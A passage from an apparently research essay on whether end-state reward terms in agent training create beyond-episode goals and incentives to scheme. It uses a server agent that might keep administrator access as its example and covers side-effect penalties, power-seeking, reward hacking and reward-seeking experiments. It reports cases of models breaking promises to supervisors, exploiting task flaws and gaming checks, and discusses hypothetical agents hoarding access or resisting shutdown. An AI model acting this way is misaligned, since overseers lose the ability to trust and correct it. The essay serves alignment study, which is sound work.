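The designer also has to decide which features of the later state count, whether they forecast that state or wait to observe it. The table below orders four kinds of term from narrow to broad, using the example of the agent that could arrange to keep administrator access to its server.

| What the term scores | Example on the server | Does administrator access raise the score? |
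|---|---|---|
| One fixed fact | Whether the files work | No |
| A list of facts | Whether the files work and the permissions are unchanged | No, and this list counts against it |
| The ability to do later tasks | How many possible jobs the agent could do next | Yes, if access makes more jobs possible |
| The overall value of the future | All the reward the agent can expect from now on | Yes, by as much as access would earn |

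The term starts to reward the agent for having access when it scores what the agent could do next instead of what is true now. Designers can write any of these terms as a reward for a good final state or a penalty for a bad one. The choice doesn't matter here, because adding the same constant to every outcome's score doesn't change how the outcomes rank.

### Checking more facts

A designer can add many tests to a check without rewarding the agent for having more options. A program that tests the files could also test the backups, user accounts and permissions, and each test would check one more fact. The agent would gain from a resource only if the designer included it in the check, for example by requiring a certain amount of free disk space. It would gain nothing from exceeding that amount.

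A designer can list the changes that the user permits and count all others as damage, which avoids having to predict every kind of damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* does this for simulated email, calendar and ticket systems. Under such a rule, an agent that kept administrator access would lose points even if nobody had anticipated this. The benchmark tested 11 models on 201 tasks each. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 percent also included a change outside the permitted list. Many of these came from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark requires the agent to ask before changing anything. On clear requests, the figure was 4.1 percent.

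Such a list covers a lot of possible damage without rewarding power. However, someone has to write the permissions for each task, and the list measures whether a change was authorized, not how much harm it did.

### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Researchers at DeepMind tried to spare designers this work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterward. An agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room can't later put flowers in it. They therefore add a reward for the ability to complete possible future tasks:

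future-task reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × V_i(s)

In each future task i, the agent must reach one particular state of the world. F(i) is the probability of that task, and in the paper every state is equally likely to be the goal. V_i(s) measures how easily the agent could reach the goal from its current state s. It is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent would need by the best route. With γ at 0.99, V_i(s) is about 0.90 for a goal ten steps away and 0 for a goal the agent can no longer reach. Breaking the vase therefore removes the credit for every goal in which the vase is whole.

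The factor D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at earlier steps. This treats discounting as a small chance that the task ends at each step. The weight β sets how much future tasks count. Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still let the agent complete its current task.

The agent estimates how well it could do the future tasks, without ever carrying them out, and receives the reward during the current episode. Premise 1, that updates never directly reward caring about later events, therefore remains true in the narrow causal sense, but the agent still benefits from leaving itself in a good position.

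Rewarding a state for its future value can be useful. *Anticipatory Planning*, a 2023 paper on robot planning, similarly counts the expected effort of later tasks. In one example, a robot has to move a block into a red region. A planner that considers only the current task puts another block in the blue region, where it gets in the way of the next task. A planner that also considers later tasks does slightly more work now to put that block somewhere out of the way.

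But people also change the world, sometimes in ways that make future tasks harder. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person eating food. Once the food is gone, the agent can't do any task that involves it, so the agent has an incentive to take the food away before the person eats it.

Their simplest example has two states. If the agent does nothing, the world moves from state 0 to state 1 and can't return, as when someone eats a dish. The agent can instead keep the world in state 0, from which it could still reach state 1 later. Apart from an initial reward that is the same in both cases, the discounted future-task rewards are

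doing nothing: γ × β × F(1)

interfering: γ × β × [ F(0) + γ × F(1) ]

If γ is 0.99 and the two tasks are equally likely, the agent earns 0.495β by doing nothing and about 0.985β by interfering. Interfering is better unless state 1 is at least 100 times as likely as state 0 to be the next goal. On the company's server, an agent with this reward might block a colleague's routine deletion of old data because some possible job would need it.

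### Comparison with what would have happened anyway

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's situation with a baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had followed some default course such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that it could also have done the task from the baseline state. In a world without chance events, the new value of each task is

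smaller of [ V_i(actual state), V_i(baseline state) ]

If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the agent earns nothing from tasks that need the food, whether or not it takes the food, so it has no reason to take it. The agent still loses credit for breaking the vase if the vase would otherwise have stayed whole. Krakovna and colleagues prove that without chance events or a task reward, no policy earns more than the baseline policy.

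The comparison also removes the reward for gaining new powers, which matters more for scheming. Suppose the server has ten possible jobs, and each one the agent can do adds a point. If the agent did nothing, it could do five of them. After action A it can do none, after B it can do the same five, and after C it can do those five and four more that require administrator access.

| Action | Task reward | Jobs within reach | Total without baseline | Total with baseline |
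|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 15 | 11 |

Without the baseline, the agent keeps administrator access. With it, the four extra jobs earn nothing, and the agent picks B.

Even with the baseline, the agent has an incentive to keep powers it would have had by default. Suppose the agent makes a mistake and staff suspend its account in response. In the baseline neither happens, so the agent loses five points. It can avoid the loss by hiding the mistake or blocking the suspension.

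Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the sushi world, the agent can take a dish off a conveyor belt before a person eats it. In the vase world, the shortest path runs through a vase. In the box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and can either leave it movable or trap it in a corner. In the coin world, the agent can collect two coins faster by pushing boxes into positions it can't recover them from.

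The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode for agents that computed the future-task reward exactly. The reversibility reward, an older method, gives credit only for being able to return to the starting state.

| Added reward | Sushi: interference | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Two coins: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
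| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reversibility reward failed in the box and coin worlds because the task made returning to the start impossible. The agent had already lost the reward, so it had nothing to gain by avoiding further damage. Only the agent given the future-task reward with a baseline avoided every unwanted act.

The exact method ran out of memory on a version with three coins. A neural network that approximated the reward could handle three coins, but it caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 0.53 with two coins. In the sushi world, adding the baseline reduced the network agent's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 acts per episode.

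The baseline is much harder to define outside these tiny worlds. Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to choose it, since "doing nothing" has no obvious meaning for many systems. Chance events make the comparison harder too. If a person might come in and knock over the vase, the agent should be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion, and nobody knows how to work that out outside a simulator. The baseline can also reward an agent for undoing its own work. In one example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

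### Why a wider range of tasks rewards power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is close to what the future-task reward measures without a baseline. Their formula for the power of a state s is

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

V_R(s) is the maximum total discounted reward an agent with goal R could obtain from s onward. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

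Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two. If it can choose among n states, all one step away, its power is n/(n + 1), so nine states give 0.9. Each additional state raises power by less than the one before. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

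The result depends on the range of goals. If the only possible goal is to be in one particular state, that state has the maximum power under the formula, even if the agent can never leave it. A term that rewarded only a completed shutdown would therefore give its best score to an agent with no options. As the range of goals widens, more resources are relevant to at least one of them, and the score gets closer to a general measure of power.

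### Collecting the same value repeatedly

At the broad end of the range, the term scores the overall value of the future. The Bellman identity implies that if this value is exact, an agent that maximizes each episode separately acts correctly. But some agents may add up their scores across episodes. If the world carries over from one episode to the next, they can score repeatedly for the same good prospects without ever using them.

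*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes this problem using an example with three states and two actions.

| State | Reward people intend | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental state with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental state | −1 | Reaches the goal state | Remains |
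| Goal state | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

People want the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always move. Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/100. A full trip then takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one each in the instrumental and goal states. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the instrumental state gets −1 per step, which is the worst possible average.

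The value of a state in this setting is the total future reward, measured relative to the average, that an agent can expect if it starts there and acts as well as possible. Only differences in value matter, so the common state's value can be set to 0. The instrumental state then has a value of 97.06, because an agent in the common state needs 100 steps on average to get there and falls 0.97 points behind the average at each step. The goal state has a value of 100 − 0.97 = 99.03. The instrumental state has a high value and a negative reward because it is useful only for reaching the goal.

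Marklund and colleagues say that a score conflates reward and value if, apart from rescaling it or adding a constant, it has the form

score = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β is above 0 and at most 1. They call β the degree of conflation, and it is unrelated to the β in the future-task reward. At 5 percent conflation, the instrumental state scores 3.90 and the goal state 99.95. An agent that stays in the instrumental state therefore collects 3.90 per step, while one that keeps making the full trip collects (3.90 + 99.95)/102, or about 1.02. The agent stays, and the reward people intended is −1 per step. With these numbers, any conflation above about 2 percent has this effect.

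Their Theorem 1 generalizes the example. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, a policy that maximizes the average score earns an intended reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof requires M to be above 9/β² and ε below β/3, so 5 percent conflation requires M above 3,600. The calculation above shows that the failure can occur at a much smaller M.

A post-episode term can produce the same failure. Suppose each step is a separate episode, and its score is the reward for the current state plus the exact value of the next state. An agent that maximizes each episode separately does exactly what people want. It moves from the instrumental state to the goal because 99.03 is more than 97.06. It also moves in the common state, where moving has an expected value of 0.97 and staying has a value of 0.

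An agent that adds up its scores does the opposite, because staying in the instrumental state gives it −1 + 97.06 = 96.06 points per episode, compared with an average of about 2.89 for the full trip. Over a long run, the next state's average value equals the current state's, so this score amounts to 50 percent conflation. More generally, a term with weight λ gives a β of λ/(1 + λ), and in this example any λ above about 0.021 keeps the agent in the instrumental state. On the server, such an agent might keep the machine ready for next month's jobs but never run any.

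Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for their example. They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't visit the most rewarding states often but can remain in a state that is valuable only for what it leads to. One case they cite is an earlier experiment in which an agent played the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward function learned from people. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It stayed at the top rung because the learned reward function rewarded it for being about to succeed.

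They also describe how a designer could include future value unintentionally. Designers often learn a reward function by asking people which of two short pieces of behavior they prefer, assuming they judge only what happens in each piece. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the learned reward will partly reflect value. When every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and there is enough data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is a complete conflation of reward with value. A reward model can therefore contain something like a post-episode term even if nobody added one.

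In one of their hypothetical cases, people want an agent to shut down, but the learned reward gives it points for taking steps toward shutting down. The agent may then stay on to keep taking those steps.

### Paying only for changes in value

Designers of simpler agents have also faced this problem. Marklund and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving closer to its goal. It learned to circle the goal indefinitely, collecting the reward on each approach.

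The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The agent gains points when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses them when it moves back. Over T steps, the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends:

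total = γ^T × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the agent continues forever and Φ stays within fixed limits, the final term shrinks to zero. The total added reward is then the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward for moving between states preserves the best policy in every environment.

In the three-state example, if Φ is the exact value and there is no discounting, staying in the instrumental state now adds 97.06 − 97.06 = 0, so the agent gets only the −1. On a full trip, the term adds 97.06 and then 1.97, and subtracts 99.03 when the agent returns to the common state. These amounts sum to zero, which leaves the original average of 0.97, so the agent prefers the trip.

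A similar fix has helped with language models. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a model scored on each step of its reasoning could raise its total by repeating needless steps. One remedy was to reward each step with its score minus the next step's score, so that later steps could not add to the total. Averaging the scores is not enough, because in *ScalePRM* (2025) the average step score made up 40 percent of one reward, and models learned to split simple operations into many small steps that were easy to get right.

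The remedy has an important limit for post-episode terms, because the final state still has some value when the episode ends. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that for tasks that end, the guarantee holds only if the agent's actions can't affect the final potential. Designers usually ensure this by setting the final potential to zero, but the purpose of a post-episode term is to make the final state count.

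Suppose the server is worth 5 points at the start of the hour. The table compares three ways of adding its value to the task reward.

| Action | Add the final value | Add the change in value | Add the change, with final potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 26 | 21 | 1 |

Subtracting the starting value takes 5 points from every action, so an agent that considers only this hour still keeps administrator access. If the final potential is zero, the agent goes back to A and breaks the files. This follows from the theorem, under which the best policy for the task reward alone remains the best policy after the term is added. But the designer added the term to change that policy.

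An agent that adds up its scores across episodes behaves differently when the designer rewards only changes. It has no incentive to hoard access, because it can't collect 20 points every hour merely for having it. But it can still benefit from seeking power if gaining access lets it earn more task reward in later hours.

### Where breadth becomes a difference in kind

One reward term might give a point if a set of files works, and another might give a point if the agent could make those files work. Administrator access adds nothing to the score under the first term, but the agent may need it to be able to repair the files, which the second term rewards. The agent could even break the files and still score under the second term, as long as it kept a backup and the access needed to restore them.

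When a term scores the best the agent could do from a state, giving the agent another option never lowers the score, and raises it whenever that option is the best way to do one of the tasks that count. A term that scores a list of facts about the state lacks this property, however long the list is. It gives the same score to any two states that agree on every listed fact, even if the agent could do far more from one than from the other.

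Terms that score ability vary in how many tasks they cover. If a term covers one easy task, a few permissions may be enough for the full score, and further power adds nothing. Almost any resource can raise the score when the term covers thousands of possible tasks, because it helps with some of them. A term for the overall value of the future rewards anything the agent could use to increase that value.

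A designer can limit this effect without narrowing the term. Adding a baseline removes credit for powers the agent would not have had by default. The designer can also score what the company's staff, rather than the agent, could do the next day, though the agent might then interfere with other people to preserve the staff's options.

The difference matters for premise 2, that updates discourage a model from giving up reward for the sake of later events. If the term rewards an agent's own abilities, the agent can give up task reward to keep administrator access and recover that reward through the term. The broader the range of tasks, the more kinds of power will make up for the lost reward.

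## What goal a model learns from an end-state term

The server agent gets no reward for keeping administrator access if the check tests only whether the files work. But the reward doesn't determine what the trained model wants, because many different goals can lead to the same rewarded actions.

Experiments on "goal misgeneralization" made this problem familiar in 2022. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts one in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Its training scores could not reveal this because running right always led to the coin, so someone had to move the coin to see the difference.

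### Five explanations for the same good behavior

Suppose that training deducts 5 points if the files are broken at 3 p.m., and that the agent now reliably chooses action B, which is slower than A but leaves the files intact. It might have learned any of the following:

- A habit. The model avoids commands that overwrite files, without aiming at any result.
- Passing the check. The model wants the testing program to report that the files work, or wants the points that follow from the report.
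- Files intact when read. The model wants the files to work at 3 p.m. and doesn't care about them afterward.
- Files intact indefinitely. The model wants the files to go on working, with no deadline.
- A general concern for the future. The model wants things to go well later for the company or for people at large, and working files are one means to that.

Only wanting the files to stay intact indefinitely and caring about the future in general are beyond-episode goals. A habit need not involve caring about consequences. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that cares whether its answer is honest but not about anything the answer leads to. He counts this as a within-episode goal, although the goal isn't defined in terms of an episode or a time limit.

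In ordinary training runs, a model of any of these kinds chooses B and scores 8, so the updates don't favor one kind over another. The kinds behave differently only in situations that training may never include.

| What the model learned | Another program is about to delete the files at 2:50 | The model could edit the test and use the faster method | The model could stop a midnight deletion at a small cost, and nobody will look |
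|---|---|---|---|
| A habit | Does nothing | Keeps to the slower method | Does nothing |
| Passing the check | Stops it or fakes the result | Edits the test | Does nothing |
| Files intact when read | Stops it | Keeps to the slower method | Does nothing |
| Files intact indefinitely | Stops it | Keeps to the slower method | Stops it |
| General concern for the future | Stops it | Keeps to the slower method | Stops it if the files still matter |

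If developers destroy the sandbox at the end of each run, the files won't exist at midnight, so training never presents the situation in the last column. Telling the two beyond-episode goals apart takes another situation, such as one in which the company decides the old files are a liability and wants to delete them. A model with a general concern for the future might help delete them, while one that wants to keep the files intact indefinitely might resist.

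These five cases are idealized, and a real model could combine all of them. The goal of passing the check also has variants. Redwood Research describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motives that would lead a model to do as well as possible in training, and sees no particular reason to expect it over the others.

### When the designer gets what she wanted

The designer added the check because people will need the files tomorrow. If training works as she hoped and the model comes to care about the files for the same reason, it has a beyond-episode goal, because it cares about what happens tomorrow. According to the argument from short episodes, training is unlikely to produce such a goal. If the model cares only about its score, the argument holds, but the model will edit the test when that is the easier way to pass.

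A model that cares only whether the files work at 3 p.m. avoids both problems. But that is a strange goal, since nobody values having working files at 3 p.m. for its own sake. The model would also let the midnight deletion go ahead.

A habit also avoids both problems, and for a narrow check it may be the best result a designer can hope for. OpenAI's reward for not reverting a user's edits applied to conduct during the run, and it looks more like an attempt to teach a habit than a goal. But a habit prevents only familiar kinds of damage. An agent that has learned never to overwrite files can still fill up the disk and break the programs that use those files.

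This doesn't show that all beyond-episode goals are equally worrying, or that wanting working files would give a model any reason to scheme. But a designer who teaches a model to care about what happens after the check can't cite the check's early deadline as proof that the model doesn't care.

### Before and after the model understands its training

Carlsmith thinks the most common story about how schemers arise begins with a model developing a goal that extends beyond the episode, for reasons unrelated to scheming. The model can develop this goal before or after it becomes situationally aware.

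Before a model understands its situation, it may not know that other episodes exist, so a goal that covers all time may work just as well as one limited to the current episode. For example, a model that practices on math problems could naturally learn the goal "solve the math problem I've been given". Even if its developers allow only five minutes per problem, the model may still care afterward whether the problem gets solved. Once the model understands its situation, it may start performing well in training to protect this goal.

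An incentivized episode ends at a point in calendar time, but a model may instead keep track of simulated steps, keystrokes or words. Nobody knows how a budget of 100 keystrokes would translate into hours once the model started to think in hours. Carlsmith takes this uncertainty as a reason to expect more goals that run past the episode, because a goal stays within the episode only if it stays within a particular stretch of calendar time. An end-state check has the same weakness. The designer thinks of 3 p.m., but the model may learn something closer to "when I have finished". If the sandbox disappears at that moment, "from then on" fits the model's experience equally well.

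On the other route, the model understands its training but doesn't yet exploit it, and its goals keep changing. Carlsmith imagines an AI scientist that eventually forms the goal of understanding as much about the universe as it can. Reflection might also produce a long-term goal. A model with a loose set of preferences about files might try to work out what it really wants, and conclude that it wants the files to be safe permanently. Some people have reached very long-term goals like this through moral philosophy. Carlsmith puts little weight on the comparison, since many people never examine their goals so systematically, and those who do often settle on short-term ones.

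Training a model not to trade present reward for later gains is more reliable before the model becomes situationally aware. Afterward, it may recognize an offer of such a trade as part of training and decline it to protect its goal.

Some current models already think about training in a way that would make this possible. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts in which the model considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later, although the tasks did not mention training or future models. In these examples, the goals it was protecting appeared to be ones its developers would approve of, but the same reasoning could protect other goals.

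Training against such trades would conflict with the purpose of an end-state term, which is to keep the model from neglecting later harm. To remove the model's concern for the files after 3 p.m., developers would have to penalize it for giving up a point to stop the midnight deletion, and that would teach it to neglect later harm. They could penalize only trades whose later benefit is trivial, but then the model would still care about important later benefits.

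Carlsmith also discusses Hubinger's idea that training might lengthen a model's horizon because scheming would raise its score. He doesn't rule this out, but he is unsure that gradient descent could find the change, because it works through small adjustments that each improve the reward. A model that cares about a slightly longer period may gain nothing if it still can't escape modification within that time. He compares the model to a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family, and says no tiny change to the man's synapses would make him devoted to the distant future.

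A term that forecasts continuation value could remove some of this difficulty, because each small lengthening of the model's horizon could earn more reward. A model that cares about the next day may leave the server in a higher-scoring state than a model that cares only about the next hour, and one that cares about the next week may score higher still. A test of the files at 3 p.m. does not provide this gradual increase in reward.

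### Motives that spread along with the reward

The five kinds of model score the same only once they all leave the files intact. Early in training, some motives lead to intact files more often than others, so those motives will become more common even if the reward doesn't depend on them.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for this effect. A trait, in their sense, is any measurable property of a model's answers, such as flattering the user. If the way of measuring it stays fixed, one update changes its average level by

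change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

The formula can be applied to the server with invented numbers. Suppose the model's written reasoning mentions the people who will use the server tomorrow in 20 percent of runs. These runs leave the files intact 90 percent of the time, and the other runs leave them intact half the time. With the deduction for broken files, runs that leave the files intact score higher. If an update makes each of these runs 10 percent more likely, the share of runs that mention tomorrow's users rises to about 21.5 percent. Without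 the deduction, the runs that break files score higher because they are faster. If an update makes each of these runs 10 percent more likely instead, the share falls from 20 to about 18.9 percent.

The check therefore reverses the direction of selection, even though it doesn't measure the model's reasoning. It would do the same for a habit of caution or a wish to pass the test, if these also correlate with intact files. The effect fades as more runs leave the files intact. Once all of them do, the covariance is zero, and the concern for tomorrow's users stops spreading but isn't removed.

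Soubki and colleagues first tested the formula on a simple simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality score, yet traits that correlated with quality became more common and traits that correlated negatively with it became rarer. A trait that no answer showed could not spread. This limit gives little reassurance that training won't spread concern for the future, since language models learn from the writing of people who often express it.

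They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for answering correctly. In runs where the suggestion was right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion on a separate test. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as likely to be correct as a random guess, which may explain why a weak model came to rely on it.

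The formula describes a model's answers but not its goals. It can predict that answers mentioning future users will become more common, but not whether a model that gives such answers would sacrifice anything for those users.

### Evidence that models learn what the grader wants

Researchers have better evidence about passing the check than about the other four candidates. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, worked with OpenAI on a way to measure how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as the file test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependence on beliefs about the grader reward-seeking.

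Simply telling a model what the grader likes is a poor test, since a capable model may disbelieve the claim or suspect that someone is testing it. So the researchers wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented invented preferences as fact, and trained the model further on them. For example, the documents might state that the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in a program and that users prefer another. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure is the gap between the two copies:

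grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f and users prefer the alternative − rate of style f when these preferences are reversed

It matters that the grader's preference conflicts with another authority's. If a model learned only that the grader likes a certain style, it might adopt that style because it assumed users liked it too, or because the documents had brought the style to mind.

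Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from one capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They used three harmless coding styles and 14 coding evaluations. Later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the gap changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied across evaluations.

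In another test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

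Each rate comes from about 300 samples. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. This makes the individual rates hard to interpret, though the gap between them should be less affected.

The researchers also checked the method on models whose motives they could be more confident about. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its tasks had a grader gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap grew much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned the same behavior less strongly.

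The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests the effect depends on how developers train a model, not just on whether they use reinforcement learning.

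The o3 result makes it more plausible that a model trained with an end-state term learns the goal of passing the check. A model that breaks a promise because it thinks the grader rewards finishing might likewise treat the file test as information about how to earn points. Such a model couldn't be relied on to protect the files, but it wouldn't necessarily care about anything after 3 p.m.

However, the study can't rule this out. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their definition covers both, and a schemer would also have a large grader gap. None of the experiments varied a reward for later states or measured how far into the future a model's goals extended.

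### Why varied training may favor general motives

Developers of agents would probably add an end-state term to several kinds of task. They might check the final state of files in one environment, calendars in another and customer records in a third, and this variety could affect which motive the model learns.

The essay *Physics of RL* explores this question with a toy model. It divides training runs into those where the AI reasons about how to get reward and those where it relies on task-specific skills. The more successful approach becomes more common, and each improves with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the task-specific skill improves slowly, or if both start equal and reward-seeking improves much faster. With many environments, practice in one also helps in others. Adding environments then makes reward-seeking more likely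 to win if it has an advantage on average and transfers to new environments at least as well as task-specific skills do.

In the simulations, reward-seeking could win out even if the model very rarely reasoned about reward at the start, as long as training included enough different environments. Each tenfold drop in that starting frequency could be offset by multiplying the number of environments by a roughly constant factor.

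The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that improving at a task without thinking about reward never helps a model do that task while thinking about reward. A reader commented that arithmetic carries over well between environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that can be used to test such arguments by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper reports experiments that support the framework across different training pipelines.

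The toy model's reasoning, applied to end-state terms, counts against the narrower candidates. Neither a habit of not overwriting files nor a wish for working files helps with calendars. "Find out what the check tests and pass it" works everywhere, but so does "leave things in good order for whoever comes next", which is a general concern for the future. *Physics of RL* notes that its analysis applies to any pattern of thought that helps across enough of training, not only to reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore favor both the motive most likely to game the check and the motive most clearly directed beyond the episode. Which gains more would depend on how common each is at the start, how often it earns the full score, and how well the checks detect gaming. An easily fooled check gives the motive to pass an advantage, which nearly disappears if only careful work can satisfy the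 check.

### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have trained models with and without an end-state term and then measured how far into the future their goals extend, although the tools to do this already exist.

Researchers could split copies of one model checkpoint into four groups and train them on the same server tasks with the same task reward. The first group would get only that reward. The second would also lose 5 points for broken files at the end of the hour, and the third would earn extra reward based on a forecast of the server's value over the next month. The fourth could lose 5 points for an untidy log that nobody will read again, to test whether any added penalty makes a model more cautious.

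After training, with the weights fixed, each model would get an offer. Partway through the hour, it learns that another program will delete the files at midnight. It can cancel the deletion, but this takes time and leaves one job unfinished, at a cost of one point. The file test at 3 p.m. will have the same result either way, and nobody will look at the server again. The quantity of interest is

effect of the term = rate of canceling with the term − rate of canceling without it

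The difference between the two groups' rates matters more than either rate alone, because a language model may protect files just because it has learned from people who would. A standard calculation suggests that each group would need about 435 offers for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent. Each group would also need several training runs, since separate runs can turn out differently.

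To help identify what the model had learned, researchers could vary how many points it must give up, from a tenth of a point to three, and move the deletion from 3:05 to midnight or to the following year. A model that wants the files intact only when the program reads them should refuse the offer for any deletion after the check. One with a steady discount, as Hubinger suggested, should give up fewer points for later dates, and one with no deadline should give up about the same number for every date. If the deletion comes at 2:50, a model with only a habit may ignore it, while one that wants the files to pass should act. An offer to protect a colleague's calendar, which no check covered, would test for a more general concern.

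The hardest part is convincing the model that nobody will look. A reward-seeker that suspects a hidden inspection might cancel the deletion to please the inspector, which would look like concern for the files. The method of Højmark and colleagues partly addresses this. Researchers could train one copy of each model on synthetic documents in which graders never examine a server after the hour, and another on documents in which they often do. If only the second copy cancels the deletion, the model is probably responding to the grader. If both do, it is more likely to care about the files.

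A positive result on the plain file test would count against the view that narrow checks leave the argument from short episodes intact, because it would show that a model can learn a goal with no deadline from a check with an early one. A refusal would be harder to interpret in a model that understands its training well, since a schemer might refuse the trade to hide what it wants. The experiment would therefore be most informative early in training and on models that rarely reason about being tested.

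## Whether a learned end-state goal would make scheming worthwhile

Suppose training has left the server agent wanting the files to keep working indefinitely. It then has a beyond-episode goal, and if it also understands its situation, it meets two of the three prerequisites for scheming. The third is concluding that gaming its training will bring it power worth having, which doesn't follow from having a long-term goal. Many people, for example, want the family house to stay standing after they die, but very few seek power to protect it.

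Carlsmith divides this last prerequisite into separate claims, any of which could be false. Good performance in training has to preserve the model's goal well enough that the model would want the resulting AI to have power. That AI then has to be likely enough to gain enough power that scheming beats the alternatives. These claims are not equally plausible for the narrow goal of keeping some files working and for a general concern for the future.

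### Whether gaming the training preserves the goal

The strongest version of the claim is that a model's goals stop changing once it starts gaming its training. On this view, the model already aims at high reward, so training can only improve its abilities, and any change to its goals would lower its score. Carlsmith calls this the crystallization hypothesis and doubts it, because goals and abilities may not be cleanly separate. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to spend on good causes. After each attempt, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Even if the altruist tries hard to stack well, these adjustments might weaken the altruism, since the altruist could come to love well-laid bricks for their own sake.

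A looser version allows the goal to change somewhat. A model that wants paperclips might accept becoming one that wants blue paperclips, since those are still paperclips. But Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the further objection that once a model games its training, its score no longer depends on which long-term goal it has. Updates could then change its goal from paperclips to staples. If the model foresaw this, it would have less reason to game its training.

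The narrow goal looks more vulnerable to this kind of drift than a general one. If the goal of having working files becomes the goal of having tidy calendars, the resulting AI does nothing for the files. A general concern for the future could change considerably, for example by giving customers more weight and staff less, and still lead the AI to achieve much of the original goal.

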